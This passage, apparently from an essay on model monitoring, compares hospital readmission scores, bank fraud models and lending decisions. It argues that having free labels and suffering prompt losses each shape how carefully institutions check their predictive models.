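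Free labels alone aren't enough to ensure monitoring, since some hospitals had them and still left their risk scores unmonitored. A bank with a poor fraud model loses money within weeks, but a hospital may never notice a cost from a poor readmission score. Because card fraud has both plentiful labels and prompt losses, it can't show which matters more. There is also no survey of banks like the one of hospitals, so this comparison is based on what banks can measure, not on how many do.

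Lending makes it a little easier to separate the effect of losses on monitoring from the effect of labels. A lender loses money both when it approves a bad borrower and when it refuses a good one, but only approved borrowers produce labels. Defaults appear in the accounts, while the profit lost by refusing good customers does not. To learn anything about the people they refuse, lenders have to run costly experiments or rely on doubtful assumptions. Losses alone therefore don't explain how carefully lenders measure each kind of mistake.
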